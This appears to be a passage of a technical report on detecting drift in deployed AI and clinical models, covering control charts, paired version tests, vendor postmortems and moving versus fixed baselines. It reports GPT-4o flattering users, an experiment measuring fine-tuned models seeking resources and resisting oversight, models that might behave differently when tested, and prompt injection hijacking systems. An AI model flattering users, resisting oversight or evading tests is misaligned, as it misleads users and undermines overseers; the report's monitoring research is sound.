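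The study used old X-rays, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. These charts cover only one trust because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the team collected the second trust's data too late.

### Telling new patients from a failing model

When accuracy falls, staff need to know whether the patients have changed or the relationship between inputs and outcomes has. In 2025, Prinster and colleagues developed a method that uses weighted conformal martingales to help distinguish the two.

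The method first records the size of the model's error on each of a set of past cases with known outcomes. When the outcome of a new case arrives, the method calculates *p*, roughly the share of cases with errors at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but if the model is getting worse, small values become more common. A simple chart starts at 1 and multiplies its value by 1.5 − *p* after each case, so a *p* of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and a *p* of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. While nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, which makes the chart a martingale, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent.

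A second chart monitors only the inputs. When this chart detects a new mix of patients, the main chart gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new patients. If the errors are then about the size expected for these patients, the main chart does not signal. If both charts signal, the new patients are probably too different from the old ones for reweighting to work. If only the main chart signals, concept drift is more likely.

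In tests on a medical survey, the method took an average of 116 observations to detect a change the researchers had introduced, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracks error rates. Both had a 1 per cent limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm. With the usual kind of guarantee, an average run length of 20,000, the advantage nearly disappeared, at 102 observations against 111. On bike-hire data, the new method was very slightly slower. The researchers later corrected their general proof, which had left out an assumption, but this didn't affect the tests.

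Process control works on AI much as it does in a factory when the model is fixed and outcomes arrive promptly. But the main chart in this method requires the true outcome of every case, and hospitals often learn outcomes late or not at all.

### Missing and delayed outcomes

When a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, staff have to wait 30 days for complete results. If the hospital assesses 20 patients a day, it will assess about 600 after a change before staff know the full outcome for the first one. Feng and colleagues suggest also charting how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as survival for five days. That would reduce the number to about 100, but the five-day chart would miss a change that affects only later deaths.

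Some methods use no new outcomes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which gives more weight to past cases that resemble current ones. If the under-fifties became 80 per cent of the blood pressure system's patients, this method would correctly estimate that the error rate had fallen to 3.6 per cent. But it assumes that P(*Y* | *X*) has not changed. If the new infection arrived at the same time, the estimate would still be 3.6 per cent, but the true rate would be 11.6 per cent.

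Analysing inputs and predictions alone cannot solve this problem in general, because the divergence is zero when outcomes change but inputs and predictions do not, as happened with the assistant that learned to find security holes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends manual review or extra labelling when estimated performance is too low or the mix of cases seems to have changed substantially.

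Estimating individual errors can still help if observable data give some sign of them. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to predict the first one's errors and adjusts the alarm threshold to allow for mistakes in those predictions. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) uses a group of models to check a commercial detector of brain haemorrhages case by case. This can direct radiologists to doubtful scans, but if an unfamiliar scanner caused all the models to make the same error, their agreement would wrongly suggest that the result was reliable.

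A language model can also act as a judge and supply the missing labels. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that a change in the mix of cases can affect both the clinical system and its judge. Retesting the judge on a fixed set of cases shows whether its behaviour on them has changed, but doctors also need to review current cases to find out whether the judge is reliable on them.

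*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines many automatic labels with a few true ones. Suppose an automatic judge finds failures in 3 per cent of 1,000 answers. In a separate sample of 50, it finds two failures and human reviewers find four, so it has underestimated the failure rate there by 4 percentage points. Adding those 4 points gives an estimate of 7 per cent. If the human-checked answers are a fair sample, the correction is right on average however poor the judge is, but a sample of 50 makes any single estimate imprecise. The method accumulates evidence over many rounds and keeps a limit on false alarms without assuming anything about the judge's accuracy.

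However, its alarm depends on the average failure rate since monitoring began, so it is slow to catch a sudden change in an old system. If the company's assistant fails 2 per cent of the time for a year and then jumps to 20 per cent, the average since the start takes 46 days to pass 4 per cent, even with perfect measurements. A CUSUM chart avoids this problem because it returns to zero while results are good.

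All these methods need true labels for a representative sample of cases, which ordinary practice often doesn't provide. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines cases where an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed, as when doctors order a confirming test only for patients who already look ill. If an AI system reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals also lose their usual way of finding errors, which is to compare the system's reading with a radiologist's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the system labels normal.

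Even a small sample can reveal a large change. The CUSUM chart for the company's assistant needed about 37 results to detect a jump in failures from 2 to 20 per cent. If radiologists read ten random X-rays a day, a similar jump in missed abnormalities would take about four days to detect. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent, which needed 2,970 results, would take almost ten months.

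## Model updates: announced and unannounced changes

When a vendor announces a model replacement, a company using the model knows when the change will happen. It can run the old and new versions on the same prompts and compare them, preferably before customers get the new one. Control charts are for detecting unannounced changes. They need higher thresholds than a one-time before-and-after test because they must run for years with few false alarms.

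### Comparing versions prompt by prompt

Suppose the company's assistant failed 8 of its 400 test prompts before an update and 16 after it. If the two tests had used separate sets of prompts, chance alone would produce a rise that large about 7 per cent of the time. But both tests used the same prompts, so the company can compare the results prompt by prompt.

Prompts that pass both times or fail both times don't help show which version is better. Say one of the original eight failures now passes, and nine prompts that used to pass now fail. If the update made no difference, each of those ten results was equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of nine or more changing from pass to fail is then 11/1,024, or 1.1 per cent, by McNemar's exact test. If the update had instead fixed all eight old failures and caused sixteen new ones, the total would still have risen from eight to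 sixteen, but the same test would give 7.6 per cent.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses this test to check whether a cheaper or faster way of running a model has harmed it, and finds that the test can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3 per cent. On 10,000 questions, that is a net loss of 30 correct answers, which is statistically significant only if no more than about 300 answers in total changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A compressed copy of a model may agree with the original that closely, but a new model probably won't agree that closely with the one it replaces.

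Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2 to 3 per cent, the company would need about 3,800 separate prompts for each version. If it runs the same prompts on both versions, and 1.5 per cent fail only on the new version while 0.5 per cent fail only on the old one, about 1,600 prompts are enough.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test sets often include several wordings of one question. If each question has *m* wordings and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the variance of the comparison is larger by a factor of about

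1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With six wordings per question and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 3, so 1,800 prompts give only as much information as 600 independent ones. Analysts usually account for this by resampling whole questions at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the wordings of each question together. They recalculate the difference between model versions for each resample, and the spread of those differences over thousands of resamples gives the margin of error.

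A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test estimates how large a change could have gone undetected. Suppose the assistant fails eight prompts before the update and eight after it, with three prompts getting worse and three getting better. The measured change is zero, but its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to +1 percentage points. The company can rule out a rise in the failure rate from 2 to 4 per cent, but not from 2 to almost 3 per cent. To halve that range, it would need four times as many prompts. It should also decide in advance how large a change it will tolerate, as makers of medical devices do in pre-approved change plans.

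A null test checks the procedure by comparing two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so a 95 per cent interval should exclude zero about one time in twenty. If it does so more often, the margins of error are wrong, and a likely cause is that the analyst counted related prompts as independent.

### Drift of a known size

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) combined these methods and tested them on changes he had made himself. He gave two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, extra training on 6,000 medical questions and answers, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Only the Qwen model has a phase for reasoning step by step before it answers.

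Kaplan compared each retrained model with a copy trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of extra training. Even training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points relative to the original model.

The main test had 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. An answer counted as aligned if the model declined resources, access or influence that its task didn't require. Another 30 questions tested whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests tested whether it would refuse. A separate language model classified the answers. Its errors matter less when comparing scores before and after a change than in an absolute score, because any bias that stays the same cancels out.

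Every version of each model answered every question twice, and comparing the two runs provided the null test. On self-interest, the interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions and settings tested, the number expected by chance. The method could reliably detect self-interest changes as small as about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama or for Qwen with reasoning off. For harmful requests, which had fewer questions and no rewordings, the smallest reliably detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so more questions would help more than a better classifier.

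A single overall score did not show the drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the fully harmful training lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But answers about self-interest became about 18 points less aligned, and answers about accepting oversight about 16 points less aligned, although the oversight result was borderline. Averaged over seven behaviours, two falls of that size come to only about 5 points, which is too small for that run to detect reliably. Kaplan wrote new questions for the two behaviours before the main experiments so that he wasn't retesting a chance result.

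The main results for self-interest, in percentage points relative to training on correct advice, were:

| Harmful share of training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable drift until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, the equivalence test put any change within 3 points either way, but the same weights were 30 points less aligned with reasoning off. The 3-point bound is therefore badly wrong for the model as a whole. It is also slightly too tight for the setting Kaplan tested, because readings of the unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers.

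About 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) hid roughly four fifths of the drift at 75 per cent. Qwen's reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, so the answers weren't covering up harmful reasoning. One explanation is that the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning first. Another is that reasoning lets its original safety training take effect. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the drift, which fits the first explanation better, but that result is less certain.

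Readings of Qwen's internal activity shifted steadily with the harmful share of its training data, even though its answers with reasoning on did not. Training on correct advice also shifted the readings, by about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content. Such readings can show that a model has changed, but not, on their own, that the change is harmful.

Kaplan tested only small models and changes he had made himself, not updates by a commercial provider. He ran most of the training mixtures only once, and none of his tests would work on a model that recognised them and behaved differently. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to test a model in every reasoning setting that customers can use, and to test it before and after a change of setting just as one would for a change of weights.

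### Updates that passed their tests

Companies have published accounts of several updates that caused trouble after release:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes too eager to please | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 (rollback began) | 4 |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude's output contains stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
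| Claude sometimes loses the most likely next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 (one model), 12 September 2025 (another) | 10 to 18 |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code forgets its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code gets an instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before release, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test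 for this sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' positive response.

OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) also describes widespread user complaints. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

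More test users probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for this update, and it judged the new version by the same kind of ratings. People often like agreement, so a chart of their approval could have shown an improvement while the problem grew. The expert testers were informally measuring something different, but no rule required anyone to act on their doubts. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

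Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the company's 2025 failures to a different cause: bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. The first bug initially sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

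Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems had occurred. By late August the complaints were frequent enough to prompt an investigation, and Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident resolved on 17 September.

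A rough calculation shows why the early stage was hard to detect. Suppose requests sent to the wrong servers failed 20 percentage points more often than usual. With 0.8 per cent of requests affected, a normal failure rate of 2 per cent would rise only to 2.16 per cent. A CUSUM chart designed for exactly that change, with 400 prompts a day and an average of a million prompts between false alarms, would take about four months to signal. With 16 per cent of requests affected, the rate would rise to 5.2 per cent, and a chart designed for that change would signal in little more than a day. The average changes little when a fault badly affects only a few requests. Anthropic could have charted Sonnet 4's results separately for each group of servers, which would have made the fault much more visible.

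The 2026 cases concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) says that neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and that users' reports allowed the company to find them. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

In March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long delays. From its tests, it had correctly predicted that answers would be slightly worse and much faster. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change. The disagreement was about what users would accept, which no better test of the model would have settled.

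The fault that erased earlier reasoning went undetected in code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most sessions on the company's machines. Staff were therefore testing a slightly different product from the one customers had. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version.

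The instruction to write less had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of testing. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction at once. A before-and-after test could have caught the drop before release if it had included that evaluation. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every future change to these instructions.

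Every change in the table had a date that someone inside the company could look up. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the spike in complaints on 29 August with that day's server change, because nobody regarded the server change as a change to the model. Much of the remedy for a provider is therefore to treat more of its own changes as updates and test each one.

### Detecting silent changes from outside

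Customers often don't have that list of dates. The best-known early attempt to measure ChatGPT's changes from outside compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large differences on several tasks. The versions were openly separate, so this was a before-and-after comparison, not a way to discover unannounced updates. The study also reported how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again (2.8 and 7.0 per cent), which Kaplan calls the closest published counterpart to his null test. He also cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

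Repeating a whole benchmark every day gets expensive quickly. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. Each request sends the single letter "x" and returns one token, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over several requests and tests whether the averages have moved. On small models, it could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods.

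The team checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They had no independent record of real changes, so they used a very strict rule that flagged a change only when the difference between consecutive days was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every fourteen months.

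That is much longer than the three-week update cycle considered earlier, and it weakens the claim that AI systems never stay unchanged long enough to establish a baseline. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation, though that is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 changes a year. The strict rule will have missed smaller changes, and no provider confirmed any of the 37. Two of the providers the team contacted didn't reply, and two declined to give details, although one of the two that declined said it made changes regularly.

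The method works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints revealed them. A provider can also obstruct the method. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks impossible there.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for probabilities by looking for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first words. The model computes a score for each candidate word, and the odds between two candidates are

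*e*^(*d*/*T*),

where *d* is the difference between their scores and *T* is the temperature. If the scores are tied, each word appears half the time. At a temperature of 0.01, an update that moves the scores apart by only 0.05 makes the odds *e*⁵, or 148 to 1, so one word almost disappears. On an ordinary prompt, where one word is already far ahead, the same update would have no visible effect.

Finding such prompts takes only trial and error. The researchers sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one on 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints. To monitor an endpoint, they sent up to five of these prompts three times a day each. If each prompt has two equally likely one-word answers, an unchanged model will give the same word all three times on a given prompt one day in four, but on all five prompts only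 about once in a thousand days.

They monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or roughly one per endpoint every five months. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because the endpoints and rules were different. One change matched a public changelog. The provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, so an application built on the first model would have been using the second under the old name.

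Testing with a few requests a day will miss a fault that affects only 0.8 per cent of traffic. *You've Changed* (2025) compares larger collections of generated text and can detect a change in the proportions when several models handle requests. It suggests that developers pool the cost by running shared observatories. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, advises testing for drift even when the version number is fixed, because providers can change compression, routing or safety filters without issuing a new version.

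None of these detectors shows whether a change matters. One of the 37 suspected changes probably reflected only a difference in how the provider converted tokens into text. A detector provides an approximate date for the change, and the company can then run its before-and-after test. A status page can also provide that date. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, listed three affected services while OpenAI was still investigating.

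By then, though, the old version may be gone. The company can still make a paired comparison if it has kept the old version's answers to its 400 prompts. It should keep the full text, not just the scores, so that it can later check the answers for problems nobody had thought of. It can't put new questions to a withdrawn model unless the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. In those cases the company could run the original itself and compare it with what the provider was now serving, after a null test to rule out hardware as the cause of any difference.

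## Fixed and moving baselines

After an accepted update or a year of gradual change, the company has to decide which past results count as normal. A fixed reference is a set of measurements that the company collects once and keeps unchanged, so the same limits apply to every later result. A moving reference is a window of recent results, such as those from the last 30 days. Each day the company adds the newest result, drops the oldest and recalculates the limits. There is little reason to move the reference for a frozen model tested on fixed prompts. The choice matters most for systems that are supposed to change, such as agents that learn from their work.

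### Agents that learn from one another

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested both baselines on a simulated group of five AI agents. Each agent kept a memory of questions and answers. At every step, it asked another agent five questions and could store the replies. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers, while 10, like a question about today's weather, had answers that changed from time to time. Only some agents received the new answers directly, and the others had to ask for them.

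To chart the group as a whole, the researchers converted the agents' answers into numbers, measured how much the group's answers differed between steps, and condensed this into one reading per step. They then used steps 100 to 300 to set fixed limits. Later readings drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms. With a moving reference of 200 steps, the readings mostly stayed within the limits.

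Helm and colleagues count the fixed chart's alarms as false, because the drift came from agents keeping up with a changing world. Agents that stuck to their first answers soon fell to about 20 per cent accuracy on the changing questions, no better than guessing, while those that favoured recent information did much better.

The moving chart, however, had an advantage that a live monitor would lack. The researchers calculated all the readings together at the end of the run, so each one depended partly on later answers. A live monitor would have to fix its measurement scale using some early period, and even a moving chart would then depend on that fixed scale.

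### How a moving reference absorbs a change

Suppose a chart signals when the latest reading is more than *k* standard deviations from the average of the previous *w* readings. At time *t\** the process jumps by an amount *δ* and stays at the new level. Helm and colleagues prove that, for every *t* ≥ *t\** + *w*,

P(alarm at time *t*) = α,

where α is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. By then every reading in the window comes from after the jump. The jump has raised the latest reading and the average by the same amount, so it cancels out when the chart compares them. The chart therefore has extra power to detect the jump for only *w* steps, and that power fades during those steps, because the expected gap between the latest reading and the average is only

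*δ* × (1 − (*t* − *t\**)/*w*).

Say the company uses a 30-day window and the assistant's failure rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, or from eight failures a day to twelve. Ignoring chance errors in the limits, the chart changes like this:

| Full days since the rise | Average in the window | Failures needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 17 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 8.9 | 20 | 2.0% |
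| 15 | 10.0 | 22 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 12.0 | 23 | 0.3% |

The moving chart's threshold climbs quickly because mixing old and new results also widens the spread. The chart has about a 45 per cent chance of signalling over the 30 days. With a fixed reference, the threshold would stay at 17 and the chance would be about 95 per cent. If the moving chart does not signal in the first month, twelve failures a day becomes its baseline.

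A jump to 20 per cent, or about 80 failures a day, sets off the alarm at once. But the first few bad days raise the average and the spread so much that by the fifth day the upper limit is about 93 failures. The alarm then usually stops, even though the assistant is still failing ten times as often as before the jump. The company could exclude days outside the limits from the window, but then a legitimate jump would keep setting off the alarm until somebody reset the chart by hand.

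A longer window absorbs changes more slowly, but it keeps outdated results for longer, so legitimate learning triggers alarms again. A shorter window makes the limits less reliable. For normally distributed readings and a 30-day window, the researchers' formula gives a false alarm on about one day in 160, compared with one in 370 when the true mean and standard deviation are known.

The proof assumes that the readings are independent and follow one unchanging distribution until the jump, and that the jump changes their average but not their spread. Helm and colleagues say the assumption of independent, stationary readings fails in practice and in their own simulation. Failure counts also violate the assumption about spread, because they vary more when the failure rate is higher. The lemma describes an idealised chart, but the cancellation behind it doesn't depend on those details.

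### Cumulative charts with a moving reference

A CUSUM chart adds up small differences, but it still has this problem with a moving reference because the differences themselves shrink. Suppose the company takes each day's count, subtracts the reference average, divides by the standard deviation and subtracts an allowance of 0.5. The chart adds up these daily scores and signals when the total reaches 5.

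If failures rise from eight a day to ten, a CUSUM chart with a fixed reference gains about 0.2 a day and signals after about 19 days on average. With a 30-day moving reference, the expected daily gain falls to zero after about eight days, when the total has typically gained less than 1, and the chart then tends to move away from an alarm. The moving version would probably catch a rise to twelve a day, because the total grows enough in the first week or so. CUSUM therefore improves on the Shewhart chart but doesn't solve the problem, as Helm and colleagues also conclude. A CUSUM with a fixed reference does solve it, but also adds up legitimate change.

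Self-starting charts, which add each reading to their reference data, have a similar weakness early on. Bourazas (2024) simulated several in *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*, each set to average 370 readings before a false alarm. When the process shifted by half a standard deviation after ten readings, they took an average of 266 to 332 readings to signal, so the alarm was of little use. When the same shift came after 100 normal readings, the versions tuned for the smallest shifts took only about 45.

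A moving reference can absorb slow unwanted change in the same way even when nobody intends it, as has happened in medical laboratories. *Calibration* (2023) describes a Norwegian study in which blood glucose readings rose over more than seven years, both in people presumed healthy and in patients with diabetes. The rise came from a succession of new reagent batches whose differences the manufacturer had not corrected, not from changes in people's health.

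According to Helm and colleagues, a moving reference tolerates learning but can miss slow harmful drift, while a fixed one catches the drift but also flags the learning. They conjecture that no monitor can avoid both failures against every adversary, but they have proved results only for the charts they studied. Those charts measure how much behaviour has changed, not whether the answers are right. In the simulation, the correct answers to 40 of the 50 questions never changed, so anyone with an answer key could tell that falling accuracy on them wasn't legitimate learning.

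### Loops that reset their own standard

The baseline can move in an improvement loop even without a control chart. At the end of a cycle, the team adopts the new version, and the next cycle starts from there. If the team compares each version only with the one before it, small losses can add up.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this danger, which drug researchers call bio-creep. It simulates a diagnostic model with two scores: sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A regulator accepts an update if neither score is more than 5 percentage points worse and at least one is better. Each proposed update lowers one score by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, alternating which score falls. Every update is acceptable compared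 with the previous version, yet after eight updates both scores are 5 points lower than at the start.

When the simulated policy tested each update only against the latest approved version, both scores declined over time. In a second simulation, the models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The policy that tested only against the original version did worst there, behaving much like one that approved everything, because after the early gains a model could get much worse and still compare well with the original.

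Two policies controlled the creep. Both required each update to be acceptable when compared with every previously approved version. They were also more cautious, and in the second simulation the policy that compared each update only with the latest version had the best average performance. Feng and colleagues designed the two policies for a constant patient population, and they warn that controlling errors becomes extremely difficult if changes in patients or outcomes keep altering which updates count as acceptable.

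In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a human version of the same process, which she called the normalization of deviance. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its boosters. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the seals. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan found no misconduct behind this. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she wrote that engineers and managers had together arrived at an understanding of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

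The pattern recurred with *Columbia*, which was damaged during launch in 2003 by insulating foam from its fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) points out that the original design allowed for neither eroding seals nor foam strikes, so the first incident of each kind violated the specification. Once NASA had decided to fly anyway, it treated later incidents as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as expected. Each decision seemed correct on its own, but the range of accepted experience kept growing, and the report compares it to "an elastic waistband". When a large piece of foam struck a booster in October 2002, managers gave the incident a lower status than earlier ones, and *Columbia* was lost two flights later.

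NASA's standard shifted through formal reviews rather than a recalculated average, and shuttle flights produced far less data than daily tests of an AI assistant. The case still shows a weakness in the remedy of keeping an absolute limit, because NASA had one and the people under pressure to launch could waive it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, decide what counts as an anomaly and grant all waivers. Likewise, the company's product manager, who wants to ship the next version, shouldn't also be able to reset the baseline.

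*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, in which instructions in the text an AI system reads hijack the system. Willison worries that people will not take this weakness seriously until it causes headline-grabbing economic harm. The argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy rather than on measurements of how companies' standards have changed.

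### Anchor tests and what they cost

A company can keep the moving chart to detect sudden changes and add two fixed checks. One is the specification limit, which people choose and which doesn't shift with the data. If that limit were 2.5 per cent, a month of results at 3 per cent would exceed it, even if the moving chart had adjusted to that level. The other is an anchor test, a fixed set of questions with fixed scoring, whose results the company always compares with the same early reference.

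An anchor test can be slow and still useful because it is meant to catch changes that accumulate. At 400 prompts a day, a month gives 12,000 results. If 2 per cent of them are failures, the monthly failure rate has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, and the difference between this month and a frozen first month has a standard error of 0.18 points. The company can therefore detect a total rise of a little over half a point, however slowly it built up.

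American schools have decades of experience with such a test. When the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) redesigned its tests in the 1980s, it kept a scaled-back version of the original running alongside them. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, reports that this allowed direct comparisons of reading from 1971 to 2012 and mathematics from 1973 to 2012. But an anchor can become outdated. The learning objectives behind the early tests included computing with a slide rule and finding books through a card catalogue. The trend lines from the older and redesigned tests also don't quite match. NAEP postponed the 2016 round of the older test to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly to save money.

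Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, argues for a moving reference instead. He would replace questions gradually and aim for scores comparable within any period of four to eight years, rather than all the way back to the first test. His model is the consumer price index, which dropped rotary phones when people stopped buying them. When a test changes substantially, Ho recommends a bridge study, in which students take both the old and the new version. The most thorough kind uses both versions in two separate rounds, so analysts can check whether the difference between the versions is changing.

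Bridging between test versions suits a national survey better than a safety test. NAEP reports averages, and its results don't lead to product recalls. Each bridge also has some error. If one link between test versions has a standard error of 0.3 points, a chain of nine independent links has a standard error of 0.9, and a bias repeated at every link becomes nine times as large. The company could use bridges to replace most of its 400 prompts while keeping a small core unchanged. It would also have to keep the grader unchanged, which is difficult if the grader is a rented language model that the vendor may withdraw.

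Even an unchanged anchor can miss a change that matters. Medical laboratories regularly measure control samples with known values, which work much like anchor prompts. *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (2019) describes a laboratory where staff accidentally began using a new batch of reagent for a kidney test without checking it first. The control samples stayed within their limits, but patients' results shifted. The laboratory noticed only because several results didn't fit the patients' symptoms or earlier tests.

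Laboratories therefore have reason to test both kinds of sample. *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change* (2021) gives a general rule for accepting a new batch: the control result must fall within two standard deviations of the old target, and patient sample results must differ by less than 10 per cent between the two batches. For the company, this would mean running each new version on the anchor prompts and on a fresh sample of real customer requests, which the old version would also answer for comparison.

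## How often to measure

Testing costs money, but a harmful change can go unnoticed between tests. In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan showed how to choose the interval by weighing the cost of testing against the harm from late detection, an approach known as the economic design of control charts. It works well for a deployed assistant that may change without notice. It is much less useful for a series of new models, because their abilities can jump on the day of a release.

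### Duncan's trade-off

*Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) lists the costs that an economic design usually includes: running normally, running with a fault, sampling, false alarms, and finding and repairing real faults. The full method sets the sample size, the control limits and the interval between tests together. Our company has already settled on 400 prompts and an alarm at seventeen failures, so it only has to choose the interval. The cost of finding and repairing real faults hardly affects that choice, because the company pays it for each fault however often it tests.

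The calculation needs six quantities:

- *λ*, the average number of changes per day;
- *L*, the loss per day while a change goes unnoticed;
- *a*, the cost of one test;
- *F*, the cost of a false alarm;
- *α*, the chance that a test of an unchanged assistant gives a false alarm;
- *P*, the chance that a single test catches a change.

If tests are *h* days apart, testing and false alarms cost (*a* + *αF*)/*h* a day. A change comes on average halfway between two tests, and it takes 1/*P* tests on average to catch it, so it goes unnoticed for about *h*(1/*P* − ½) days. The total cost per day is therefore

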